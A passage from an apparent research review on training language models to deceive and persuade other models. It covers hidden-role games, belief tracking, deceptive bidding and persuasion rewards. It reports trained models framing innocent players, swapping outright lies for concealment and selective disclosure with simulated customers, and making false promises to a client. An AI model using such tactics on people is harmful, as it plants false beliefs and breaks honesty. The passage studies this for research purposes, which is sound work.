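The result is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and λ sets how much predictability matters. With λ at 0.5, an agent that succeeds while the surrogate predicts 70% of its actions earns 0.3 for each remaining step, or 0.6 if the surrogate predicts only 40%.

In one of the two games, a minnow has to cross an arena without being caught by a shark. An ordinary minnow took a fairly direct route. One trained with λ at 0.5 moved briefly towards the shark, then curved away in a gentle wave and slipped past. It won often and was hard to predict, and Shymanski and colleagues compare its path to baiting a predator. They also added random noise to an ordinary minnow's movements, but this didn't make it as hard to predict, so the trained minnow had learned something more structured than randomness.

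The shark followed a fixed rule that pointed it at the minnow's current position, so although the minnow's path may look like a feint, the shark had no expectations to exploit. The surrogate made predictions, but it only helped set the minnow's reward and never controlled the shark. The shark's losses therefore can't show that the minnow gave it a false belief.

A surrogate can also fail because it is too simple, even if nothing has misled it. In the other game, where an agent crosses a grid while an observer puts obstacles in its way, the surrogate was a decision tree with at most three yes-or-no tests before each prediction, so it could sort situations into no more than eight groups. An agent can make such a surrogate fail by behaving in a way that takes more than eight groups to describe, though a better model might predict that behavior accurately.

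Shymanski and colleagues didn't test their agents against a different kind of predictor or an opponent that learns. They list both as future work, along with surrogates based on neural networks. Their results show that agents can learn to defeat a particular kind of simple model, but not whether the same behaviour would mislead other opponents.

### Opponents whose beliefs are on record

Researchers can test belief tracking more directly if they know exactly what the opponent believes. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play 50-round matches of hide-and-seek against simple programs. In each round, both players choose one of two options at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse.

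Some of the programs form beliefs about the other player. The simplest, ToM0 (ToM stands for "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others), estimates how often the player picks each option. ToM1 models the other player as a ToM0 learner, and ToM2 models players at either of these levels. Because the opponents are programs, the researchers could read off both the probability that the opponent would choose a given option in the next round and the probability it assigned to the language model choosing that option. This let them separately measure the model's payoff, how well it predicted the opponent's actions and how well it tracked the opponent's beliefs.

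An agent must be able to tell what its opponent believes before it can deliberately choose actions to change that belief. The experiment therefore tests an ability that deception by belief tracking would require, although nobody asked the models to deceive the programs.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in two separate experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned it on records of earlier matches, with the best reply to the opponent's next move as the correct answer. In the second, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for predicting the opponent's move and responding correctly. Both experiments used the same six opponents, including ToM2 and a program that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss. The researchers then tested the trained models against GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model that had not been a training opponent.

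| Training | Opponent | Score as seeker | Score as hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ToM2 | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| Fine-tuning | ToM2 | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | −14.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Win-stay, lose-switch | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | ToM2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

Fine-tuning improved the model's scores against ToM2 by 15.8 points as seeker and 13.2 as hider. But a player who tosses a coin every round scores 0 on average against any opponent. Most of the seeker's improvement and all of the hider's could therefore have come from the model no longer being predictable, which doesn't require understanding ToM2.

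Against GPT-5.4, the fine-tuned model roughly broke even as seeker but won only about 35% of rounds as hider. There is no score against GPT-5.4 from before the fine-tuning, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement carried over in either role. The reinforcement-learning experiment also lacks matching scores from before its training began.

The reinforcement-learning model did best against the win-stay, lose-switch program, the opponent with the most mechanical habit. With only two options, the program's last choice and result completely determine its next choice, and the model won about 88% of rounds against it as seeker. Between update 100 and update 600, the model's score as hider rose from 25.1 to 33.4 against this program but fell from −7.3 to −17.5 against GPT-5.4. As seeker, it improved against both. Each figure comes from only 20 matches, but the hider results are what we would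 expect if training had taught the model to exploit habits that GPT-5.4 doesn't have.

Payoffs can't show whether a model has an accurate idea of its opponent. If the opponent is 55% likely to choose the first option, a seeker who puts the probability at 95% makes the same choice as one who gets it right. Xie and colleagues therefore examined the estimates directly, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had fine-tuned to write down its prediction before choosing. This fine-tuning had also improved the model's scores against ToM2 in both roles. In six recorded matches, its estimates of what the opponent believed had a mean squared error of 0.0161, while answering 50% every time would have given an error of 0.0105. Fine-tuning had reduced the error in its estimates of the opponent's next move from 0.168 to 0.131, but answering 50% every time would have given an error of 0.052.

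Six matches is a small sample, and because the questions took a different form from those in the game, the model's answers may understate its ability to track beliefs. But GPT-5.4 had the same difficulty in a larger test of 24 recorded matches. Its error in estimating the opponent's beliefs was 0.0272, compared with 0.0126 for the constant answer.

In another experiment with 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best available option 67% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96% of the time when the researchers gave it the correct belief. This suggests that inferring the belief was harder for the model than acting on it. Xie and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show that the model reasons about minds, because a simple rule could turn the correct belief into a good choice.

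Qwen2.5-7B also depended on being told what type of opponent it faced. When Xie and colleagues trained it to estimate the probability of the opponent's next move, its error was 0.012 with that information and 0.052 without it. Further training with the information missing from half the examples improved its estimates against ToM1 and ToM2 but worsened them against ToM0. Bayesian belief manipulation also depends on knowing how the other players behave, which an agent that meets a stranger has to work out from the stranger's actions.

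A model's written reasoning can make it seem to understand an opponent better than it does. In one reinforcement-learning run, Qwen2.5-7B's stated prediction, stated best reply and final choice agreed with each other more than 99% of the time, but its estimates of the opponent's next move were worse than answering 50% every time.

Xie and colleagues propose a sharper test, similar to Heyes's remedy. The opponents would offer the same simple cues, but a player who tracked their beliefs would choose differently from one who only reacted to the cues. The MindGames persuasion experiments make a related comparison by varying whether the persuader already knows what the target believes. In hide-and-seek, the recorded beliefs are exact only because the opponents are programs, and Xie and colleagues caution that they are not validated models of human mental states.

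## Language models trained in hidden-role games

Hidden-role games record how each player votes, but not what each player believes. If a model has learned a general way of deceiving, it should still win votes when the voter is a different model from the one it trained against. He et al. tested this with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model that is small by current standards.

### Six games and two kinds of training

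He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had already published the games in *SocialGym*, along with ratings of ten models that had played them. Three games were used for training and three only for testing.

| Game | Use | Hidden side | How the hidden side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | 2 of 6 players, who know each other | Survives until the others no longer outnumber it |
| Undercover | Training | 2 of 6, whose secret word differs slightly from the others' | Survives until one player from each side remains |
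| Insider | Training | 1 of 5, who knows a word the others must guess | The others guess the word but vote for the wrong player |
| Spyfall | Testing | 1 of 4, who doesn't know the location the others share | Survives until one other player remains |
| Resistance | Testing | 2 of 5, who know each other | Three missions fail |
| Chameleon | Testing | 1 of 5, who doesn't know the others' secret word | Avoids the vote, or is caught but guesses the word |

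In the first stage of training, He and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to imitate the turns that GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B took in 292 winning performances. These came from the *SocialGym* tournament, in which each model had played against nine others.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, Qwen3-4B took one seat, frozen copies of the imitation model filled the rest of its team, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, always played the other side. Qwen3-4B's reward depended on whether its team won, with a penalty for replies that the game couldn't read. It played each deal eight times, and the algorithm compared the results. If it won two of the eight games, the algorithm strengthened the moves in each win three times as much as it weakened the moves in each loss. If it won all eight, the model learned nothing from that deal. Each update used 36 deals, so 180 updates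 took about 52,000 games.

In the tests, the trained model played every position on one team. It played 60 deals on each side of each game, first against Gemma-3-27B and then against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not an opponent in training.

### The retained gain on each side

The table gives win rates over all six games, with 360 games behind each figure.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
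|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority side, Gemma (training opponent) | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Majority side, Qwen3.8 (new opponent) | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Hidden side, Gemma (training opponent) | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden side, Qwen3.8 (new opponent) | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

He and colleagues don't calculate retained gains, but their paper gives the figures needed to do so. Measuring gains from the imitation model isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. For the majority side after 180 updates, the retained gain is (57.2 − 40.8) ÷ (61.1 − 44.4), or 0.98.

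| Retained gain | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side | 16.4 ÷ 16.7 = 0.98 (± 0.6) | 13.4 ÷ 22.0 = 0.61 (± 0.4) |
| Hidden side | 0.0 ÷ 22.5 = 0 (± 0.3) | −1.9 ÷ 12.0 = −0.16 (± 0.6) |

The margins are rough 95% ranges. A win rate near 50% over 360 games is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and the difference between two such rates by about 7. On the hidden side, dividing the 7-point uncertainty in the gain against Qwen3.8 by the 22.5-point gain against Gemma gives the margin of 0.3. The true margins are probably somewhat smaller because every version of the model played the same deals. But the margins leave out chance differences between training runs, and only one training run faced Qwen3.8.

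Even with these margins, the two sides clearly differ after 180 updates. The hidden side could have kept up to about a third of its gain without the test detecting it, but it is unlikely to have kept most of the gain.

The combined retained gain of 0.42 hides this difference because it describes neither side, although it supports He and colleagues' general statement that the gains hold against an unseen opponent. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) also combines the sides. It reports that a model trained on Werewolf won an average of 61% of its games against other models, but half of those games were on the villagers' side.

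The hidden side's decline between 180 and 240 updates comes from two of the test games and has little to do with opponents. Against Gemma, the Resistance spies went from 52 wins in 60 to 27, and the Chameleon from 58 to 40. Those two games account for 43 lost wins, but the total over all six fell by only about 38, so the hidden side must have improved slightly in the other four. The model had overfitted to its training games. Its spies stopped sabotaging many of their missions, and one Chameleon announced, "I need to eat some cheese", then unsuccessfully guessed that the secret word was its own clue, "moo".

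### From false statements to accusations

To see how Qwen3-4B deceived, He and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, label its speeches in the games against Gemma. They gave Claude every player's role but not the version of Qwen3-4B that had produced each speech. They kept a label only if the words Claude quoted as evidence appeared in the speech. They also read 40 labels themselves and agreed with all 16 that concerned framing or white lies.

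| Share of hidden-side speeches | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse a player known to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| State a known falsehood about the game | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Contain a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

(The row for known falsehoods leaves out Undercover.)

A false claim about the game is risky because another player may know it is false or notice that it contradicts the record. An accusation is harder to refute. In one game of Chameleon, the secret word was connected with wool, and a citizen gave the clue "south". The trained Chameleon, who didn't know the word, repeated another player's clue, "wool", and then repeated a third player's complaint that "south" didn't fit. All five players voted for the innocent citizen.

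The tactic looks general, since people also join in accusations against whoever seems out of place, but this Chameleon's way of carrying it out may not be. It copied its opponents' sentences almost word for word. This copying rose from 2% of hidden-side speeches to 45% after 120 updates, then faded. Gemma evidently tolerated it, but human players would probably notice that one player only repeats the others.

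The preference for statements that are hard to refute also appeared outside the games. *AI-LieDar* (2024) provides scenarios in which being useful conflicts with being truthful, such as selling a product with a known fault. Using these scenarios, He and colleagues ran 290 dialogues, with GPT-6-Luna playing the human and judging the replies.

| Outcome of the dialogue | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
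|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Outright falsehood | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning replaced outright falsehoods with partial lies, which here means concealing the problem or being evasive about it, often by disclosing selectively. It had no clear effect on how often the model told the truth. So a style of deceiving learned in games about werewolves and secret words carried over to conversations with simulated customers. The test didn't measure whether the customers believed anything false, so its results are evidence of the model's habits rather than its ability to deceive a new target.

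### Did the deception fit only its training opponent?

He and colleagues suggest that the learned deception had adapted to Gemma. The comparison between the two sides seems to support them, but it isn't quite fair, because replacing Gemma with Qwen3.8 changed the opponents the hidden side had to convince but not the villagers' teammates. When a villager calls for a vote, most of the players it has to convince are its teammates, and in the tests they were all copies of it. In one game of Werewolves, three villagers repeated their teammate's speech word for word, and all four then voted out a werewolf. The majority side always starts with more players, so if its members agree and are right, the hidden side can't outvote them.

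The majority side's retained gain of 0.98 is therefore poor evidence that persuasion carries over. It does suggest that the model got better at finding hidden players, because their behaviour changes with the opponent. The model also picked hidden players more often when voting in games against the nine other models in the *SocialGym* ratings.

Some of the hidden side's improvement against Gemma involved no deception. Resistance spies, for example, learned to sabotage 98% of their missions, up from 64%, which should generally help against any opponent. If they also sabotaged more against Qwen3.8, their talking may have become less effective there, since the hidden side's total didn't rise. He and colleagues report that total only for all six games combined, so readers can't check this.

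Qwen3.8 may also be a better detective than Gemma. The untrained model won only 26.7% of its hidden-side games against Qwen3.8, compared with 45.8% against Gemma. The learned deception might work on many weak detectives and fail on strong ones, in which case it would be less narrow than an exploit of Gemma alone. Testing this would require several new opponents of different strengths.

But Qwen3.8 could be fooled. Imitation had already raised the hidden side's win rate against it from 26.7% to 37.5%, and reinforcement learning against a single opponent did not raise it further. The winners that Qwen3-4B imitated had played against nine different models, so any trick that worked on only one of them would have appeared in few of the examples. This fits the idea that training on varied targets makes deception more general, which researchers have tested more directly by training models to persuade.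 The evidence here is weaker because imitation also cut the share of incoherent speeches from 17% to 5%, so the hidden side may have won more often just because it drew less attention to itself.

A formula from a simpler game offers another check. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, studied Mini-Mafia, in which a detective knows who the mafioso is and has to convince a villager, while the mafioso tries to talk the villager out of it. They found that three numbers predict the result well:

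log-odds of a mafia win = v × (m − d)

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between *m* and *d*. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If *m* exceeds *d* by 1, the mafia wins 62% of the time when *v* is 0.5 and 88% of the time when *v* is 2.

Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to 14,000 games among ten models that had no special training for the game. The formula predicted the results for held-out combinations of models with 77% less error than a constant guess of 50%. It used a single deception score for each model, whoever was listening, so the ability to deceive looks fairly general among these models. However, the same model played at least two of the three roles in every game, which limits how many different pairings the test covered.

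If Qwen3-4B had also improved by raising a single deception score, its log-odds against Gemma and Qwen3.8 should have risen in a fixed proportion. They didn't:

| Change in the hidden side's log-odds of winning | Against Gemma | Against Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| From imitation | +0.24 | +0.50 |
| From 180 updates of reinforcement learning | +0.99 | 0.00 |

Qwen3.8 seems to have responded twice as much as Gemma to what the model learned from imitation, and not at all to what it learned from reinforcement learning. The factor of two means little, because each imitation figure is uncertain by about 0.3 and Mini-Mafia is a much simpler game. Still, one general skill that kept increasing doesn't easily explain the whole pattern. He and colleagues' interpretation is more likely, though the evidence for it comes from only one training opponent and one new opponent, with no human players.

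### Practising against itself

Self-play might avoid this problem because it has no fixed opponent, and He and colleagues tried it too. After 40 updates, the model won 68.6% of the training games against Gemma, up from 56.7% after imitation. It had never played Gemma during reinforcement learning, yet it did as well as the model that had practised against Gemma for the same number of updates, which won 68.1%. The early improvement therefore didn't depend on practising against Gemma.

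The published figures combine both sides, so it is unclear whether the hidden side's share of that improvement also carried over. There is also no later result to compare, because near update 90 the self-play model broke down and began producing text until it reached the length limit. It did so again when the researchers restarted it. Training one seat against Gemma did not collapse this way in the main run or in any of the eleven repeats.

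Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, kept self-play going in Werewolf with a model of the same size. They first trained it on games played by human experts. During self-play, GPT-5 checked whether each speech was natural for a player and showed some reasoning, and a speech that failed earned no reward. The researchers also stopped training when too many speeches failed. Without these measures, training broke down, and the model's common faults included repeating the game's instructions and mixing languages.

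A filter like this should stop a model from learning to talk nonsense about quiet lamps, because the sentence would earn no reward even when it won the game, but the model could still learn a natural-sounding accusation that happens to work on only one listener. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Jiang and colleagues compared their model with its untrained version and did not report games against any other model, so the gain could come from exploiting one opponent or from a general skill at manipulating beliefs.

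An earlier Werewolf agent practised against more varied opponents and then played against people. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) describes how an ordinary language model proposed several things to say and a small trained network chose among them. The network practised against its own earlier versions and against language models with different playing styles. Training could change only which of the language model's suggestions the agent used, so there was little scope for it to learn strange exploits.

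As a werewolf among six people, this agent won 67% of its games, while a simpler agent without the trained network won 54%. Among six copies of the trained agent, the trained agent won 70% and the simpler one 61%. The gain against people was therefore at least as large as the gain against AI, the opposite of what He and colleagues found with Qwen3.8. But each figure comes from about 100 games, so the 13-point gain against people has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The people also knew which player was the AI. A version trained only by self-play won 66% of its games among the copies, a difference from 70% that is well within the margin of error.

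*Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) found that its AI werewolves did worse when a person joined the game. Two kinds of trained player won 78% and 81% of their games as werewolves in one all-AI line-up, but only 65% and 63% in nine-player games that included one person. The researchers report that people often found the AI werewolves suspicious, for example because they all voted for the same player. This may be a habit that people notice and AI opponents overlook. However, one person among nine seems unlikely to account for the whole drop, and the games with people also left out some GPT-4 players whose reluctance to vote had helped the werewolves.

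### Rewarding a model for moving votes

He and colleagues rewarded only the result of the game. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that this often failed. Zhang and colleagues trained models in each of four roles in Avalon, a game similar to Resistance, and only the Assassin clearly improved. The Assassin can win at the end by working out which player is Merlin, so this role depends mainly on reading other players. The Minion, who has to mislead them, made no steady progress. Zhang and colleagues' models had no winning games to imitate first, which may partly explain why He and colleagues had more success.

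Zhang and colleagues then rewarded deception more directly. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf does. The trained model played the Minion, chose an innocent player to blame, and received a higher reward when the others voted for that player instead of the Werewolf. The table shows the change, in percentage points, between the first 20 and the last 20 steps of training.

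| Model trained as the Minion | Votes for the chosen player | Votes that spared the Werewolf | Wins for the Werewolf's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B four times, the change in votes for the chosen player ranged from 7.0 to 26.3 points. That range is almost as wide as the range across models in the table, so the table is weak evidence that some models are much better than others at learning to manipulate. DeepSeek-7B's result could reflect either a real advantage or a lucky run.

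Longer speeches are another possible explanation. Qwen2.5-7B's messages grew longer in all four runs, and a listener that gives too much weight to long messages would reward that. Length can't fully explain the gains, because DeepSeek-7B gained far more with only a moderate increase in message length. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether their agents moved votes through evidence, clarity, repetition, confidence or a weakness of the particular models listening.

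The Avalon experiment measured influence more cleanly. The other players voted on a proposed team, read one message from the trained model, and voted again, so the first vote showed what they would have done without the message. The share of votes that ended in the trained model's favor rose by 10.6 to 21.3 points, depending on the model, which shows that the messages themselves changed decisions. However, the listeners were again the fixed models used in training.

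Zhang and colleagues tested one of their trained models on new opponents, but only on the majority side. In nine-player Werewolf, it played all the villagers in 100 games against each of nine models, which played the werewolves. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. At the start of training it had won about 10% of games, so most of the improvement probably carried over. However, there are no results for the untrained model against the same nine opponents, so the retained gain can't be calculated.

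As in He and colleagues' tests, the villagers were all copies of one model, and most of the players each villager had to persuade were other copies. The higher ratings people gave to transcripts of the trained model's games also concern the villagers. Nobody tested the Minion on voters it hadn't trained with, though that test would bear most directly on deception.

### Deceptive bids and a single client

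Ying and colleagues tested their deceptive bidders in nine new scenarios. Before the test, the models' written instructions had changed, but their neural networks had not. Each model had revised its instructions once, after five rounds of bidding for a single contract. For the most successful strategies, the researchers had also added advice to win at all costs and told the model that ethics came second. They compared these models with ones that had neither the advice nor the practice. They did not test a model with the advice alone, which would have shown how much the practice contributed.

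Because GPT-4o was always the client, the results show only that the strategies carried over to new tasks. Even that is less surprising given that the client received the same instructions in every scenario. It had to judge from the conversation alone which bidder had promised to meet the requirements, offered better value and seemed reliable, and it had no way to check any claim.

In all the scenarios, too, neither bidder could honestly satisfy the client. In one, a shop owner wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer would work for $3,500 but needed 21 days, and the other could finish in 10 days but charged at least $6,500. Each developer missed one requirement and could hide that by falsely promising to meet it. The same lie works for a website, a consulting project or a shop fitting if the client believes it, so a model could reuse it in nine more scenarios without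 a context-independent "meta-skill".

The lie might well work on people in the same position. Two human experts read 50 of the conversations and picked the same winner as GPT-4o 96% of the time. Ying and colleagues drew these conversations from all their experiments and don't say how many involved the strategies that carried over. The experts also had only the written record, whereas a shop owner could ask to see earlier websites or call a previous customer.

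## Language models trained to persuade other models

Researchers have also trained language models on a simpler task than hidden-role games, in which players know that someone is lying to them. In the simpler task, one model, the sender, tries to move another model, the target, towards a claim or request. The target's weights are frozen, and the sender earns more reward the further the target moves. Unlike hidden-role games, these experiments record the target's stated position directly. Several also tested the trained sender on new targets.

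A sender can persuade a target without deception, for example by quoting accurate crash statistics to convince it to wear a seat belt, which causes no false belief. But the rewards in these experiments depend mainly on whether the target is persuaded, so training can reinforce misleading arguments as readily as honest ones.

One obvious way to take advantage of this is selective disclosure. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, describe a scenario in which a hospital's chief medical officer wants the head of critical care to adopt a new protocol for detecting sepsis. The officer knows that the accreditation body has already flagged the old protocol, but the head of critical care doesn't, and resists at any hint of an administrative motive. A sender playing the officer would probably do better by discussing the medical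 evidence and not mentioning the accreditors.

### One training target and two new ones

Cheng and You trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to argue for claims taken from debates and online forums. The target, Llama-3.1-8B, rated its position on a seven-point scale from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"). Cheng and You then tested the trained model on models from two other companies. The table shows how far each target's position moved on average over three rounds of argument.

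| Target | Untrained sender | Trained sender | Gain | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (training target) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.17 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.4 |

A second training algorithm gave retained gains of 1.4 and 0.4. Cheng and You infer that the sender did not purely learn to exploit one architecture. The result with Mistral supports that, but the claim is modest and the gain with Qwen is small. On claims from one of the four sources, the trained sender moved Qwen slightly less than the untrained one did.

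A single message from the untrained sender shifted Mistral by 1.21 points, a fifth of the whole scale, but didn't move Llama on average. Because Mistral is easy to move, a point of movement may mean less with it, and a retained gain of 1.9 doesn't mean that the sender learned more about Mistral than about its training target.

Two reasonable ways of allowing for this lead to opposite conclusions. In percentage terms, training raised the movement by 81% for Llama, 25% for Mistral and 8% for Qwen, so the sender seems to have lost most of its improvement with Mistral and Qwen. The other way is to compare the sender with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that Cheng and You tested on the same targets. Training closed 16% of the gap between the two with Llama, 70% with Mistral and 23% with Qwen. By that measure, the improvement carried over completely, since training closed more of the gap with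 Mistral and Qwen than with Llama.

The choice of targets also limits the conclusion. All three are chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on similar text, so they may share weaknesses. Cheng and You report that the trained sender put more information into its messages. That should help persuade a careful reader, but it would also help persuade one that gives too much weight to any detailed message. A person or a much stronger model might not make that mistake.

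### Predicting the target's objections

A sender might be more persuasive if it knew what the target was thinking. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) gave its sender two kinds of prediction before each turn. The sender first listed reasons why someone might reject its claim. A small separate network then read the conversation so far and estimated how strongly the target agreed with three of those reasons.

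To measure persuasion, Han and colleagues asked the target to rate its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, each from 0 to 4, and combined the answers:

agreement = 50 + 12.5 × (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite)

A target that rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 before the conversation scores 25. If it rates both 2 afterward, it scores 50, and the sender has moved it by 25 points. Using both ratings corrects for a target that agrees with everything.

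Han and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, as senders, with and without the predictions. The training target was always Qwen2.5-7B. The table's first row shows how many more points each sender moved that target after training. The other rows show retained gains, calculated from averages over three sets of topics.

| Target | Qwen sender | Qwen sender with predictions | Llama sender | Llama sender with predictions |
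|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (training target) | +6.3 points | +10.8 points | +9.0 points | +13.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.20 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | −0.84 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.82 | 0.89 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.56 | – | – |

Most of these figures are high, and two of the new targets were considerably stronger than the training target. The exception is Microsoft's Phi-4. The Qwen sender trained without predictions moved Phi-4 by 16.2 points, down from 21.5 before training. The Llama sender, trained the same way against the same training target, kept its entire gain with Phi-4.

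The cause of this failure is unclear. Han and colleagues found that the Qwen sender repeated itself more as training went on when it had no predictions to use. The repetition may have hurt persuasion more with Phi-4 than with the other targets, but they didn't test this.

The predictions helped most with the training target, so the retained gain fell in four of the six comparisons. This is probably because the network that estimated the target's attitudes had learned from conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The list of objections should depend less on the target. When Han and colleagues asked two of the new targets for their own reasons, the answers resembled the sender's guesses about as closely as the training target's answers did. The Llama sender still moved both of its new targets slightly further with the predictions than without them.

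The trained Qwen sender learned to use predictions of its target's attitudes, though a separate network made those predictions. When Han and colleagues removed them, the sender moved the training target by 14.5 points instead of 19.2. The untrained model gained nothing from having the predictions. The network predicted the exact rating 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Replacing its predictions with the target's real answers added only 0.2 points, so a rough idea of the target's attitudes was nearly as useful as an accurate one.

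### Rewarding changes in the target's own answers

Liu and colleagues built the target's attitude into the reward. After each of the target's replies, they made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked the target three yes-or-no questions. These were whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. They read off the probability the target gave to each answer:

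belief score = average over the three questions of (probability of "yes" − probability of "no")

reward for the turn = (new belief score − previous belief score) ÷ 2

If the score rises from −0.8 to 0.2, the turn earns 0.5. The copy is then discarded, so the questions don't affect the conversation and the sender never sees the answers. The sender also receives 3 points if the target finally accepts the proposal, 1 if it accepts conditionally, −1 if it makes no decision and −3 if it refuses. A judge model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for strategy.

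The questions measure the target's receptiveness but not whether it believes anything false, so a rising score could come from tact, good evidence or manipulation.

Qwen3-4B was trained to persuade Qwen3-14B. In each scenario, the target's hidden profile gave it one of four kinds of resistance, such as a dislike of pressure or an opinion tied to its self-image. Across 120 new scenarios, training raised the rate of full acceptance from 5.0% to 52.5%. Without the belief score in the reward, the rate reached only 35.8%.

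Liu and colleagues then tested the sender on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, using 60 of the scenarios. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in full acceptance.

| Sender | Qwen3-14B (training target) | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 52% | 75% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 38% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 23% | 18% |
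| Qwen3-14B | 18% | 12% | 10% |

The trained sender beat every other model with every target, including much larger models. But Liu and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3-4B only on the training target, where it scored 5.0%, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the improvement from training carried over to the two new targets.

Qwen3-14B gives a rough lower limit on the retained gain. It is a larger relative of the untrained sender and outperformed it with the training target. If the untrained sender would also have done no better than Qwen3-14B with the new targets, the retained gain is at least 1.3 with Luna and 0.7 with Haiku. Each percentage comes from 60 conversations and is uncertain by about 12 points either way, but a large part of the improvement very probably carried over.

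It is less certain what carried over, because all three targets followed the same written procedure. The procedure told them to accept once the sender had resolved every meaningful concern and to end the conversation if the sender kept repeating itself. The sender may therefore have learned only how to satisfy that procedure, which would work on any model that followed it. Ying and colleagues' bidding experiment had a similar problem, since its client received the same instructions every time.

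One of the sender's tactics fits this explanation. Across the training variants that Liu and colleagues compared, the chance of acceptance was 16 percentage points higher in conversations where the sender spelled out who would do what and by when. A detailed plan can resolve a concern in theory, and a simulated target cannot find out whether anyone will carry it out.

The targets also differed in ways the averages don't show. In 20 of the 60 scenarios, the target's position was tied to its self-image. The sender won full acceptance from its training target in 13 of these scenarios, from Luna in 16, and from Haiku in only 6.

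### What varied targets add

Each of these senders practised on a single target model. Cheng and colleagues varied the targets, using the simulated Old Bailey judges that follow different rules for updating their beliefs. The sender played the prosecution and was rewarded for raising the judge's belief in guilt, whatever the real jury had decided. In one of the trials, from 1800, the jury acquitted George Gowens of robbing a woman of a one-pound note, but the sender would still get a higher reward the more it raised the judge's belief in his guilt.

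One group of senders trained only against Bayesian judges. The other trained against a mixture that included judges who stick to their earlier beliefs, judges who over- or under-react to evidence, and judges who are swayed by a coherent story. Each cell in the table gives the average rise in belief after Bayesian-only training, then after mixed training. Judges started with a belief of 0.5, so the largest possible rise is 0.5.

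| Sender | Mixed judges | Bayesian judges only | Judges fitted to real verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.406, 0.455 | 0.454, 0.491 | 0.257, 0.440 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.397, 0.443 | 0.431, 0.493 | 0.204, 0.344 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.445, 0.456 | 0.500, 0.476 | 0.419, 0.390 |

The advantage of 2.5% to 12% for mixed training comes from the first column, which favours mixed training because the test judges resembled the ones those senders had practised on. The last column is a harder test. Cheng and colleagues estimated how judges had weighed evidence in 446 sessions of the real court, then simulated judges with those habits. With these simulated judges, mixed training raised the change in belief by about 70% for two of the senders but lowered it by 7% for the third.

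The middle column is more surprising because two senders did better with Bayesian judges after mixed training than after practising on Bayesian judges alone. Bayesian-only training therefore can't have found the best response to those judges. Variety may help partly by making good tactics easier to find. For example, a judge who over-reacts to evidence might reward a promising argument before the sender can present it well enough to persuade a Bayesian judge.

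The judges were also less varied than they look, because GPT-5-mini played all of them, following different equations. A phrase that confused GPT-5-mini itself could have worked on every judge, and training against a mix of them would not have discouraged it. Ruling that out would require training against judges played by different models.

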